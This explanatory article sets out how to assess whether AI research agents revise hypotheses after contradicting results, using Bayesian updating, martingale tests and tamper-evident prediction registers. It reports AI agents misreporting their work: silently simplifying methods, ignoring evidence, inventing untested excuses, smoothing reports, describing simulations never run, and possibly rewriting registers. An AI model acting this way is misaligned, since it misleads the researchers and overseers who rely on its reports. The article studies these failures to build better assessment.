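# Assessing whether AI research agents revise hypotheses when results contradict them

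## What counts as revising a hypothesis

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan and run experiments over many steps, and reports what it found. The tools may be a code editor, a queue for training jobs or a laboratory instrument. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that goes from a research idea through code and experiments to a written paper. Other agents only run experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left one running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time.

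On those numbers, most of what an agent tries fails, so how it responds to failure matters a good deal. It may count a failed prediction as evidence against the hypothesis, ignore the result, drop a good hypothesis after one bad run, or write up the work afterwards in a way that hides the failure. To tell these responses apart, an assessor has to know what a result can show and which parts of the record to trust.

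### One cycle and the records it leaves

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes on the model's tool call, adds the tool's output to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition is met.

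One research cycle takes many turns of that loop. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a full cycle from a ten-week run in which a single agent designed an image-recognition model through about a hundred experiments. The agent first reads its research log. It proposes a hypothesis that changes one thing, edits the code to match, and logs its motivation, the literature behind the idea, the change and the computing budget. Then it submits the training job and stops. When the job finishes, the agent reads the accuracy from the training log and records the result, the difference from the best model so far and a short interpretation. If accuracy has gone up, it keeps the change; otherwise, it restores the old code and begins again.

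A researcher should make a prediction before the experiment, stating what the measurement will show if the hypothesis is true. Safdar and Saadeldin's log entry has a place for the motivation but not for an expected number, so a reader can see that an idea failed but cannot always tell how far the result was from what was expected.

The run log is everything the system records during a run. Part of it is prose the agent writes, including its plan before an experiment, its reasoning along the way, and its interpretation of the outcome. The rest is the action record, which the agent does not compose. It contains tool calls and their results, training logs, and the history of code changes. The report is the summary or paper the agent writes about the run.

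An assessor cannot rely on an agent's written account in place of the record of its actions. Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) run research agents on an industrial recommendation system and point out in *From Trajectories to Evidence* that the proposals and summaries a model writes can contain unsupported statements or leave out what a later step needs. The assessor also needs the results of every round, not just the last. Their agent adapted methods from 30 papers, over several rounds each. For 26 of the methods, some later round beat the first, and for 22, the last round fell below an earlier best. For those 22, a report based only on the last round would miss the agent's better earlier result.

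Some scaffolds don't let results change the research idea being tested. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) groups together several agents, including Agent Laboratory and MLR-Copilot, in which results change the code, the plan or a hypothesis within a fixed question, but not the research idea. In a system by Miyai and colleagues, the hypothesis stays fixed too. An assessor who finds that such an agent never gave up its idea learns very little about the model, because the scaffold kept the idea fixed.

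### A change that brings no gain

Suppose an agent is working on a small language model. It believes that a certain change to the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much the other words in a text affect the processing of each word, will make the model better at long texts. It predicts a gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy on questions about long documents. To test this, it trains one copy of the model with the change and one without, scores both on the same questions, and finds no gain.

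A result disconfirms a hypothesis if it is less probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Equal scores meet that condition if the test could have shown a 2-point gain, and how much they should lower the agent's confidence can be calculated. "Believes" is shorthand here. We can observe what an agent writes and what it does next, which may differ, without settling whether language models have beliefs.

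### Why the result does not dictate the response

It is tempting to say that the agent should now give up its idea. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why that does not follow, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended his argument from physics to all knowledge, which is why philosophers speak of the Duhem–Quine problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the heart of it is that a hypothesis alone implies nothing about what anyone will observe. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background conditions and much else. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions and P for the prediction:

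(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies P.

If P turns out false, it follows only that at least one item in the bracket is false. In Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

In the attention case, the prediction depends on several other assumptions, any of which could be false even if the hypothesis is true. The code must actually apply the change. The two copies must have had the same training in every other respect, for long enough and on enough data for a difference to emerge. The questions must depend on distant parts of the document, and there must be enough of them to distinguish a 2-point difference from chance.

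Such assumptions do fail in practice. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe deploying a research system of that name in more than ten scientific fields. They found that when the coding agent met an obstacle, it would simplify the method instead of finding the cause, and would not report the change. The experiment then no longer followed the plan. Zhuang and colleagues therefore accept a result as valid only after four checks: that the code implements the proposed change, that the run finished, that the comparison followed the protocol, and that the defining mechanism of the source paper is still in place. They treat whether the change caused the observed effect as a separate question. A null result can pass all four checks, but it then counts only for the conditions tested.

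An agent should limit a revision to the conditions it tested, because the result may not hold elsewhere. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that removing Mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised the score on a small benchmark by 0.68 points. On a harder benchmark with a larger model, putting Mixup back raised the score by 0.77 points. An agent that had permanently rejected Mixup after the first experiment would have been wrong.

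When Newton's mechanics failed to predict the orbit of Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by postulating a planet called Vulcan, but this failed, and general relativity later explained the anomaly. An assessor therefore cannot mark an agent down merely for blaming an auxiliary assumption. But the assessor cannot accept every such excuse either, because, as Quine argued, one can hold on to any belief "come what may" by making large enough adjustments elsewhere. The assessor can examine whether an agent that blamed the code or the data then checked them.

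### Seven responses to anomalous data

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) draws on the history of science and studies of students to propose seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theories. The responses differ in whether the person accepts the data, whether the person explains the data, and whether the theory changes. The last column below applies each response to the agent whose attention change brought no gain.

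| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | Goes on tuning the new attention and never mentions the equal scores |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | Blames a faulty scoring script and throws the scores out |
| Excluding | Yes or maybe | No | No | Declares that its hypothesis was never about this kind of document |
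| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Notes the result as a puzzle for later and keeps the hypothesis |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | Reads the equal scores as a sign that the test is too easy to separate the models |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly | Now holds that the change helps only above a certain text length |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gives up the claim that the change improves long-text accuracy |

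Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported it but led them to add an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. An agent responding this way would write that it cannot tell whether the equal scores are trustworthy, and stop there.

People readily reject data that contradict their expectations. In one study that Chinn and Brewer cite, 45% of chemistry undergraduates whose correct measurements contradicted their expectations attributed the discrepancy to experimental error. In another, the experimenter told subjects that contradictory data had a 20% chance of being mistaken, and the subjects often assumed that such data were mistaken. Training runs also vary by chance, so an agent can always blame chance for a contradictory result.

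Chinn and Brewer's list is useful for describing what a research agent did with a result, but it leaves open whether the agent was right to do it. They were writing about science teaching, where the teacher knows the right theory and wants students to change theirs. With the research agent, nobody knows in advance whether the attention change works. If the scoring script really is broken, the agent is correct to reject the scores. Giving up the hypothesis because of them would be a mistake, yet it would count as theory change, the only successful category on the list.

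### Five behaviours to tell apart

An agent revises a hypothesis when a disconfirming result leads it to weaken, change or abandon the hypothesis, and this alters what the agent does next. Partial revision counts. For example, an agent has revised its hypothesis if it expected an effect of 2 points, now expects half a point, and plans a larger test accordingly. An agent that drops the attention change because its computing budget ran out has not revised its hypothesis, because the result did not cause the decision. An agent that finds a bug, fixes it and repeats the test has not revised its hypothesis either, though it has done nothing wrong.

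An agent that says it will change direction has not revised its hypothesis unless its experiments change too. Late in Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the agent adopted a new attention block and then tried five narrow variations on it, which all failed. Its notes from this stretch include "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another modification of the same sort. The same agent responded better when it tested splitting attention into several parallel "heads", which is standard practice in image models. It tried this twice, lost 1.13 points and then 0.36, and stayed with a single head.

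Persistence means continuing to hold or pursue a hypothesis after results that should have led the agent to revise it. Ríos-García and colleagues describe an agent working on a simulation of atoms. It mistook a directory for a file, blamed the resulting failure on the heating rate, and went through three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author of the study, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even with clear contrary evidence the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

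Premature abandonment is the reverse, dropping a hypothesis on evidence too weak to justify it. The agent with the attention change would do this if it gave up after a single run on a few dozen questions, too few to reveal a 2-point gain. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, faults the decision to stop pursuing a set objective, not the negative finding itself. Sun and colleagues also list premature abandonment among the failures of their system, but they seem unsure how easy it is to spot. They rate it as visible in their inventory, but their summary matrix lists it among the failures that no agent in the system can notice.

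An agent rationalises when it protects a conclusion with an untested explanation made up after the result. In one of Sun and colleagues' projects, a bug inverted the reward in a search over possible moves, so the program pursued the worst option at every step. The system explained the poor performance with a coherent story about how the search rule balances exploration, and never inspected the reward values. For the attention change, "the gain will appear in larger models" is a reasonable conjecture, but it becomes rationalisation when the agent uses it to keep its conclusion without trying to test it.

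Narrative smoothing happens in the report, when the agent describes the run as more orderly than it was and leaves out failed ideas and changes of mind. Suppose the new attention turns out to save memory, and the agent's paper presents saving memory as the aim from the start. The agent may have revised its hypotheses properly during the run and still have misled its readers. Sun and colleagues note that published papers show polished final configurations and omit much of the process that led to them. A model trained on such papers has presumably seen a lot of smoothing.

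### What a correct answer leaves open

All five behaviours are compatible with a correct final answer. If the attention change does nothing, an agent that revised its hypothesis after a sound test will report no effect, and so will one that abandoned the hypothesis after a run whose code never applied the change. If the change does work but the test was faulty in a way the agent never discovered, an agent that persisted despite what looked like good contrary evidence and one that protected its belief with an untested excuse will both report a gain and be right by luck. Any of these four agents can also tidy up its account of the work afterwards without changing its answer.

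A benchmark that scores only answers cannot distinguish an agent that revised its hypothesis in response to evidence from one that reached the right answer by luck, and a lucky answer gives no assurance about the next problem. For this reason, Ríos-García and colleagues examined the steps of each run. By their labelling, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

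The assessor has to check for two opposite errors, holding on to a hypothesis too long and dropping it too soon. If a measure covers only one of them, an agent can score perfectly by always making the other, either dropping every idea at the first null result or never dropping any. The same agent can make both errors. In Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the agent that kept modifying the same attention block also retreated to small, safe proposals for several turns after any conspicuously bold idea failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

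## How far a result should move a belief

An assessor needs to know how far a result should have moved the agent before calling its response persistence or premature abandonment. Bayes's rule calculates how confident the agent should be in a hypothesis after the result, using its confidence beforehand and how probable the result was under each hypothesis.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In terms of odds, the rule is

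P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

H means the hypothesis is true, not-H means it is false, and E is the result. The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the agent's probability for the hypothesis before the result, called the prior, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards, called the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not-H) is the probability of the result if it is false. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not-H). The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

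A result is disconfirming if its likelihood ratio is below 1, because it then lowers the odds of the hypothesis. A result with a ratio of exactly 1 has no bearing on the hypothesis, even if it looks disappointing. The ratio does not depend on the prior, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can disagree about the hypothesis and still agree on how strong the evidence is.

### The attention change in numbers

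The agent that altered its model's attention mechanism gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the change adds 2 points of accuracy, against the alternative that it adds nothing. It measures a gain of 0. There is a 10% chance of a bug that makes the change inert, in which case the agent has in effect compared the old model with itself.

The answer depends on the standard error of the measured gain, the typical size of its chance error. Call it s, in points. If chance errors follow the usual bell curve and there is no bug, a measured gain of 0 is exp(−2/s²) times as probable when the true gain is 2 as when it is 0, where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If there is a bug, a gain of 0 is equally probable under both hypotheses. With b for the chance of a bug,

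likelihood ratio = (1 − b) × exp(−2/s²) + b.

For a standard error of 1 point, exp(−2) is 0.135, and the ratio is 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1, or 0.22. The prior odds of 1.5 fall to 0.33, a probability of 0.25. The table repeats the calculation for other standard errors. Its second column estimates how many questions it would take to reach each one if both copies of the model answer about half of the questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes.

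| Standard error | Questions needed | Likelihood ratio, 10% bug chance | Belief after, 10% bug chance | Belief after, 1% bug chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 points | 1,250 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1 point | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 points | 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.015 |

In practice both copies tend to fail on the same hard questions, which reduces the number of questions needed. But training also varies by chance from run to run, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation, so the agent has to train more copies to account for it.

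The agent learns almost nothing from 50 questions, so its belief should stay at 0.60. Even with 1,250 questions, its belief should fall only to about 0.50. An agent that writes "the hypothesis is refuted" at that point has overreacted, although the result did go against the hypothesis. Premature abandonment here means sharply lowering a belief when the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The likelihood ratio cannot fall below b, the chance of a bug, however many questions the agent adds. If that chance is 10%, the agent's belief cannot fall below 0.13. Once its belief is near that limit, the agent would gain more from reading its own code than from adding another 20,000 questions. If it cuts the chance of a bug to 1%, by running a unit test or checking that the two models' internal outputs differ, its belief drops to 0.015. With a standard error of 2 points, the same check lowers the belief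 only from 0.49 to 0.48, so the agent should add questions first.

The calculation also shows how much to suspect the code. After a null result with a standard error of 0.5 points, the probability of a bug rises from 10% to about 22%, because a bug is one of the few ways a true hypothesis could have produced that result. The agent is right to become more suspicious, but it should not write as though the bug were established. If it finds one, the experiment is not evidence about the hypothesis, and the agent's belief in the hypothesis returns to 0.6. If a thorough inspection finds none, that belief should drop to about 0.0005.

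The same approach works for any source that may be broken. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies it to an observer who is told a coin's probability of heads by a source that is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. The ideal observer keeps using the stated probability while new tosses are consistent with it and drops it once they are not, sooner if r is small.

Repeating the experiment with the same code does not remove the floor on the agent's belief either. Suppose the agent runs the 1-point test twice and gets no gain both times. If it multiplies the two likelihood ratios as though the runs were independent, its belief falls to 0.07. But a bug in the shared code would spoil both runs, so its belief should be 0.15. After ten such runs its belief should still be 0.13, but if it keeps multiplying, it will be almost certain that the hypothesis is false.

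Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied this mistake in small artificial worlds where they could compute the exact posterior. Each model saw six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and every report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when they erred independently, 1.7 when the correlation between them was 0.3, and one when they were copies. A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 worlds where the reports erred independently, which moved their answers further from the exact posterior because it discarded evidence. An assessor therefore has to ask what repeated runs share before deciding whether to count ten failures as ten pieces of evidence, as one, or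 as something in between.

### Altering the hypothesis instead of dropping it

An agent can also respond to a null result by changing the hypothesis, for instance by saying that the new attention helps only in very long documents. That may be true, since an effect can depend on the conditions, as Mixup's did. Or the change may be an ad hoc rescue, whose only merit is that it saves the hypothesis from the result.

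Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a legitimate revision from an ad hoc rescue. He judged the series of versions of a theory that scientists put forward as results come in, rather than any single version. A new version is progress if it predicts something the old one did not and at least some of its new predictions come true. The series degenerates if each version only accounts for the last failure. The proposed planets Neptune and Vulcan were both legitimate revisions because astronomers could say where to point a telescope. Vulcan would have become an ad hoc rescue if they had kept changing its predicted position to places nobody had yet searched.

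Lakatos's criterion has two parts when applied to a research agent, and evaluators can check both in the run log. The altered hypothesis has to predict a result that the agent does not yet have, such as a 2-point gain on documents above a stated length, and the agent then has to test that prediction. An agent fails both parts if it only writes the restriction into its report.

Bayes's rule shows why the new test is necessary. If we ignore bugs, the agent's original 0.6 might have been made up of 0.5 for "the change helps at the lengths tested" and 0.1 for "it helps only in longer documents", with the other 0.4 for no effect. A null result with a standard error of 0.5 points all but eliminates the first possibility, but it doesn't separate the second from no effect, because both predicted it. Their odds stay at 0.1 to 0.4, so the restricted hypothesis now has a probability of 0.2. The agent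 can fairly say that this hypothesis has become more probable, but it can't justify keeping the 0.6 it had for the broader claim. A 2-point gain on longer documents, measured with the same precision, would raise the 0.2 to above 0.99.

Shrinking the predicted effect works the same way, but a smaller effect takes more data to test. If the agent now expects half a point, the null result with a standard error of 0.5 points counts only mildly against that prediction, with a likelihood ratio of 0.61. To test half a point as sharply as it tested 2 points, the agent needs a standard error four times smaller and therefore sixteen times as many questions, about 320,000. It may reasonably decide that half a point is not worth that many questions, in which case it should report the smaller effect as untested.

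### A test that needs no right answer

In the worked example the assessor knows the likelihoods. One property of rational belief allows a check without them. A rational agent's expected future belief equals its present belief. If it expected to be less confident tomorrow, it would already have grounds to be less confident today. In symbols,

E[b_next | b_now] = b_now,

where b is the agent's probability for the hypothesis and E here means the expected value. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

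After the null result, the agent's belief stood at 0.13. Inspecting for bugs had a 22% chance of finding one, which would return the belief to 0.6, and a 78% chance of finding none, which would drop it to 0.0005. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.13. The agent therefore knows that its belief will move, perhaps a long way, but the expected change is zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They take many questions, record the model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning, and fit the line

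Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε,

where Δb is the change in belief, b_prior the starting belief, β₀ a constant and ε the leftover error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a rational agent it is zero. If it is positive, the model tends to drift further towards whatever it already favoured, which they call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 ends up moving 0.08 further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 0.1.

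The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A prompt asking for critical thinking barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it. On the forecasting questions, which had known outcomes, set-ups with higher scores made worse forecasts, so the score seems to measure something harmful.

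But the models in the study by He and colleagues were reasoning over material they already had. The study left new outside evidence, which a research agent gets from every experiment, for later work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each ran ten-round campaigns, choosing which proteins, reactions or materials to test next and receiving real measurements from published datasets. In these campaigns, the slope was negative for every model. The models overreacted to incoming data, and their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

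Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the score. A judge model has to infer the agent's belief, and its readings contain error. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, and the change looks like a reversal. This gives even a rational agent a negative slope. For a simulated agent that followed Bayes's rule exactly, the ordinary score was −0.035, while a corrected score, which uses the reading from one step earlier to cancel the error, was 0.002. They report the overreaction that remained after this correction. Independent reading errors push the slope down, so they cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

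The two results are compatible if models entrench when they only think and overreact when they see data. An assessor watching behaviour could easily confuse overreaction with entrenchment. In the biochemical study, the models' beliefs showed that they were following recent data too closely, but their behaviour looked like attachment to an old idea because they kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tested. The models explored more widely when the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and left them a statistical tool.

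The martingale test detects biased changes in belief, but an agent that never changes its mind has a Δb of zero every time and scores perfectly. The test therefore requires a separate check that the agent's beliefs move at all. It also needs many runs, since any single belief may rise or fall for good reasons. The martingale property is defined over the agent's own expectations, while an assessor can only average over actual outcomes. The two agree only if the agent's starting beliefs were calibrated, meaning that ideas it rated at 0.9 succeed nine times in ten. An agent that starts every project at 0.9 when half the projects fail will predictably lower its beliefs, even if it weighs each result perfectly. For the same reason, an assessor cannot run the test on a set of cases picked because the hypothesis failed.

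In a related check on a single case, the assessor asks the agent before the experiment how probable each outcome is and what it would believe after each. The average of those later beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should equal its present belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests models' stated beliefs against this requirement, the law of iterated expectation. It also points out that an agent can act on beliefs that fail this test. Failure therefore shows that the stated beliefs are inconsistent, but not that they are insincere.

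### Belief paths against an exact reference

In artificial tasks the likelihoods are known exactly, so the assessor can compare each of a model's updates with the correct one. The psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards used such a task with people in 1966. An experimenter draws poker chips one at a time from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and after each draw the subject estimates how likely it is that the chips are coming from each bag. If one bag is 70% red and the other 30% red, each red chip multiplies the odds on the redder bag by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. Eight red chips and four blue ones should raise the subject's probability for the redder bag from 0.5 to about 0.97. People revise their estimates in the right direction but usually not far enough.

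*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also presents evidence piece by piece, but uses four other settings instead of the bags. It tests seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest setting, the model sees 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate of the probability of heads after t flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + t), so three heads in ten flips give 0.33. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction. Those of small models stayed too close to 0.5, as people's do, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

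In the second setting, the model reads a user's film ratings, infers which of four types of viewer the user is, and predicts the user's rating of another film. On a scale where 0 is an exact match with the Bayesian answer and 100 is the worst possible, the distance for the viewer's type fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest, while the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some distance from the Bayesian answer was to be expected, because the models were given only the average ratings for each type and the reference used the full distributions. Still, the larger model was better at inferring the user's type and worse at predicting the rating that followed from it. This is a concern for research agents, which may update a hypothesis properly and then fail to change their plans to match.

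The other two settings, a Reddit dispute told in stages and a triage conversation with a patient describing symptoms, have no exact reference for how far a belief should move. The models sided with a poster more when talking to the poster than when reading the same facts passively. In triage, they raised between 54% and 95% of urgent cases to emergencies.

Accuracy also depends on how many results arrive at once. For the same coin, the smallest Qwen model was off by 26 points on average with one flip per message and by 15 with ten.

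These are small models by late-2026 standards, and Samanta and colleagues read their beliefs straight from the probabilities of the answer letters, with no chance to reason first. Reasoning makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on worlds of fictional proteins, giving them every probability they needed and asking for an updated belief after each experiment. None of the five models updated accurately when it had to answer immediately. With reasoning switched on, the three that had such a mode came close to the exact answer, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed to simulate but had no way to run code, and it reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python, it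 matched the ideal agent there too.

A research agent normally has a code tool, so it should be able to do the arithmetic of updating. But in an ordinary run, nobody asks it for a probability or supplies the likelihoods, as someone did in the protein worlds. That may be why Ríos-García and colleagues found agents ignoring evidence so often, while models asked directly for their beliefs tend to revise them too much. A model can overreact to a result when asked about it, yet ignore the same result when moving on to its next tool call. Nobody seems to have measured both behaviors in the same runs.

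### When nobody agrees on the likelihoods

One objection is that real hypotheses do not come with likelihoods. Nobody knows that the chance of a bug is 10%, and "the change helps" does not specify a gain of 2 points, so if the assessor makes up these numbers, the calculated change in belief is made up too.

An assessor who is unsure of the prior and the chance of a bug can use ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.8 for the prior and 5% to 20% for a bug. After the test with a standard error of 2 points, the belief should then lie between 0.29 and 0.73, and no choice within those ranges justifies a fall of more than about 0.12. After the test with a standard error of 0.5 points, it should lie between 0.03 and 0.44. These bands are wide, but they are enough to identify some errors. An agent that remains at 0.8 after the more precise test is wrong on every assumption in the ranges, and so is one that drops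 from 0.6 to 0.1 after the less precise test. If some assumptions in the ranges would justify an agent's revision, the assessor should leave the question open.

Assessors could also use coarse categories. The statistician Harold Jeffreys sorted likelihood ratios into bands of strength, and an assessor could similarly call a result weak evidence against the hypothesis if the ratio is between 1/3 and 1, moderate if it is between 1/10 and 1/3, and strong if it is below 1/10. Two assessors who would never agree on 0.22 may well agree on "moderate", and they can then ask whether the agent's response was of about that size. Assessors should mark cases near the edge of a band as borderline, such as the test with a standard error of 0.5 points and a 10% chance of a bug, which has a ratio of almost exactly 1/10.

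Where many similar hypotheses have known outcomes, an assessor can check the size of updates against what turned out to be true, without needing likelihoods. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) did this with 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given line of cancer cells. Each model saw results from related experiments one at a time and stated a probability after each, and a withheld experiment determined whether the hypothesis was true. If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it doubled should turn out true at twice the odds of those whose odds it left unchanged. Every model tested made updates that were too large. Those of Qwen3 answering without reasoning were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale, while Claude Opus 5 and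 GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Training a version of Qwen3 on the accuracy of its probabilities brought its updates close to the right size. Most fields, including the design of new attention mechanisms, have too few hypotheses with known outcomes for this kind of check.

The assessor can also check whether the agent's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues asked each model how probable every answer was for every animal, then checked whether its overall belief followed from those figures. *BASIL* (2025) similarly compares a model's stated posterior with the one its stated prior implies. Neither check requires people to agree on the right likelihoods.

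This requires a model's stated probabilities to be stable, and often they are not. Lei and Cooper (*Elicitation Matters*, 2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict the rest. The predictions and their apparent certainty changed with the wording of the prompt, whether the model answered the queries separately or together, and the order in which the points arrived. Under Bayes's rule, the order of a fixed set of results should not affect the final belief. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often contradicted one another, but that the stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. An assessor should therefore ask for the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in the same conversation, with the same wording each time.

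Consistency is also easy to fake. An agent that rates every result as equally probable whether its hypothesis is true or false can do the arithmetic correctly and never have to change its mind. If it chooses its likelihoods after seeing the result, it can justify any response, so the assessor needs likelihoods that the agent committed to beforehand, for example in a belief registry.

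## Having the agent record predictions and beliefs

Human researchers preregister studies by filing their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for preregistering studies in which AI agents are the subjects. Without preregistration, researchers can stop once the results look good, switch to another outcome measure, or report only some of their runs, and extra runs with AI agents cost almost nothing. A research agent that launches its own experiments can do the same.

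### What an entry contains

Before each experiment, the scaffold should require the agent to state its hypothesis, its confidence in that hypothesis, the result it predicts and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The table shows a completed entry for the attention change. The entry is for the more precise test, which has a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Field | Entry made before training starts |
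|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 12, 3 March, 14:05, stamped by the scaffold |
| Hypothesis | The new attention mechanism adds about 2 points of accuracy on questions about long documents |
| Rival | It adds nothing |
| Belief | 0.6 |
| Test | One copy with the change and one without, 20,000 questions |
| Predicted result | A gain of about 2 points, and at least 1 |
| Result that counts against it | A gain below 1 point |
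| Probability of that result | 0.12 if the hypothesis is true, 0.98 if it is false |
| Belief afterwards | About 0.15 if the gain is below 1 point, 0.98 if it is above |
| Inconclusive if | A training job crashes, or the two copies had different training data |
| Next step | Below 1 point, inspect the code, then drop the change. Above 1 point, test longer documents |

The dividing line is 1 point because a measured gain of exactly 1 is equally probable under the hypothesis and its rival. Most of the 0.12 comes from the 10% chance of a bug. An assessor can check the entry before the experiment runs. The agent should expect a result below 1 point 46% of the time, and the two later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6, as they should. If the gain is exactly 0, the belief should fall to 0.13. An agent that then writes 0.5 has departed from its own entry and should explain why.

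The agent must be able to add entries but not edit them, and the scaffold should timestamp each one. A common safeguard is to give each entry a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match unless they recompute that entry's hash and every later one. An agent with full access to the file could do this, so the assessor should keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't change it. The assessor should also search the action record for earlier jobs with the same set-up, because an agent could run a small trial first and then record the result as a prediction.

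*Hearsay* (2026), a study of who can audit the records that agent scaffolds write, gives an example of such a register. Each experiment has a signed, dated entry written before it ran. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written, one held in part and 11 missed. The researchers did not score the other two, which depended on a prediction that had missed. The paper lists every miss and the few measures that the researchers set only after reading a result.

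### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) builds a register of this kind into a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol and tests it on a materials science problem. The agent had to determine which crystal structure a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts is most stable for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. It knew some textbook chemistry but could learn how this particular model behaved only by running it.

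The agent begins by registering a hypothesis. The registry gives the hypothesis an identifier and stores its statement, an observation that would test it, and the agent's probability that it is true, with a written reason. The hypothesis stays in the registry, separate from the conversation, for the rest of the run.

Each hypothesis has its own event log. The software adds events to the log but never deletes or overwrites them, and it chains them with hashes. It replays the log from the start to find the hypothesis's current status.

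After a test, the agent attaches the result as evidence, labels it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability. For evidence from a computation or an analysis, the probability changes only if the agent certifies that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the evidence stays in the log, marked as insufficient, and the probability is unchanged.

When the agent asks for a verdict, the registry accepts "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. A hypothesis that the agent cannot test further becomes dormant, with a stated reason. The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if the originals have a verdict or at least one piece of evidence.

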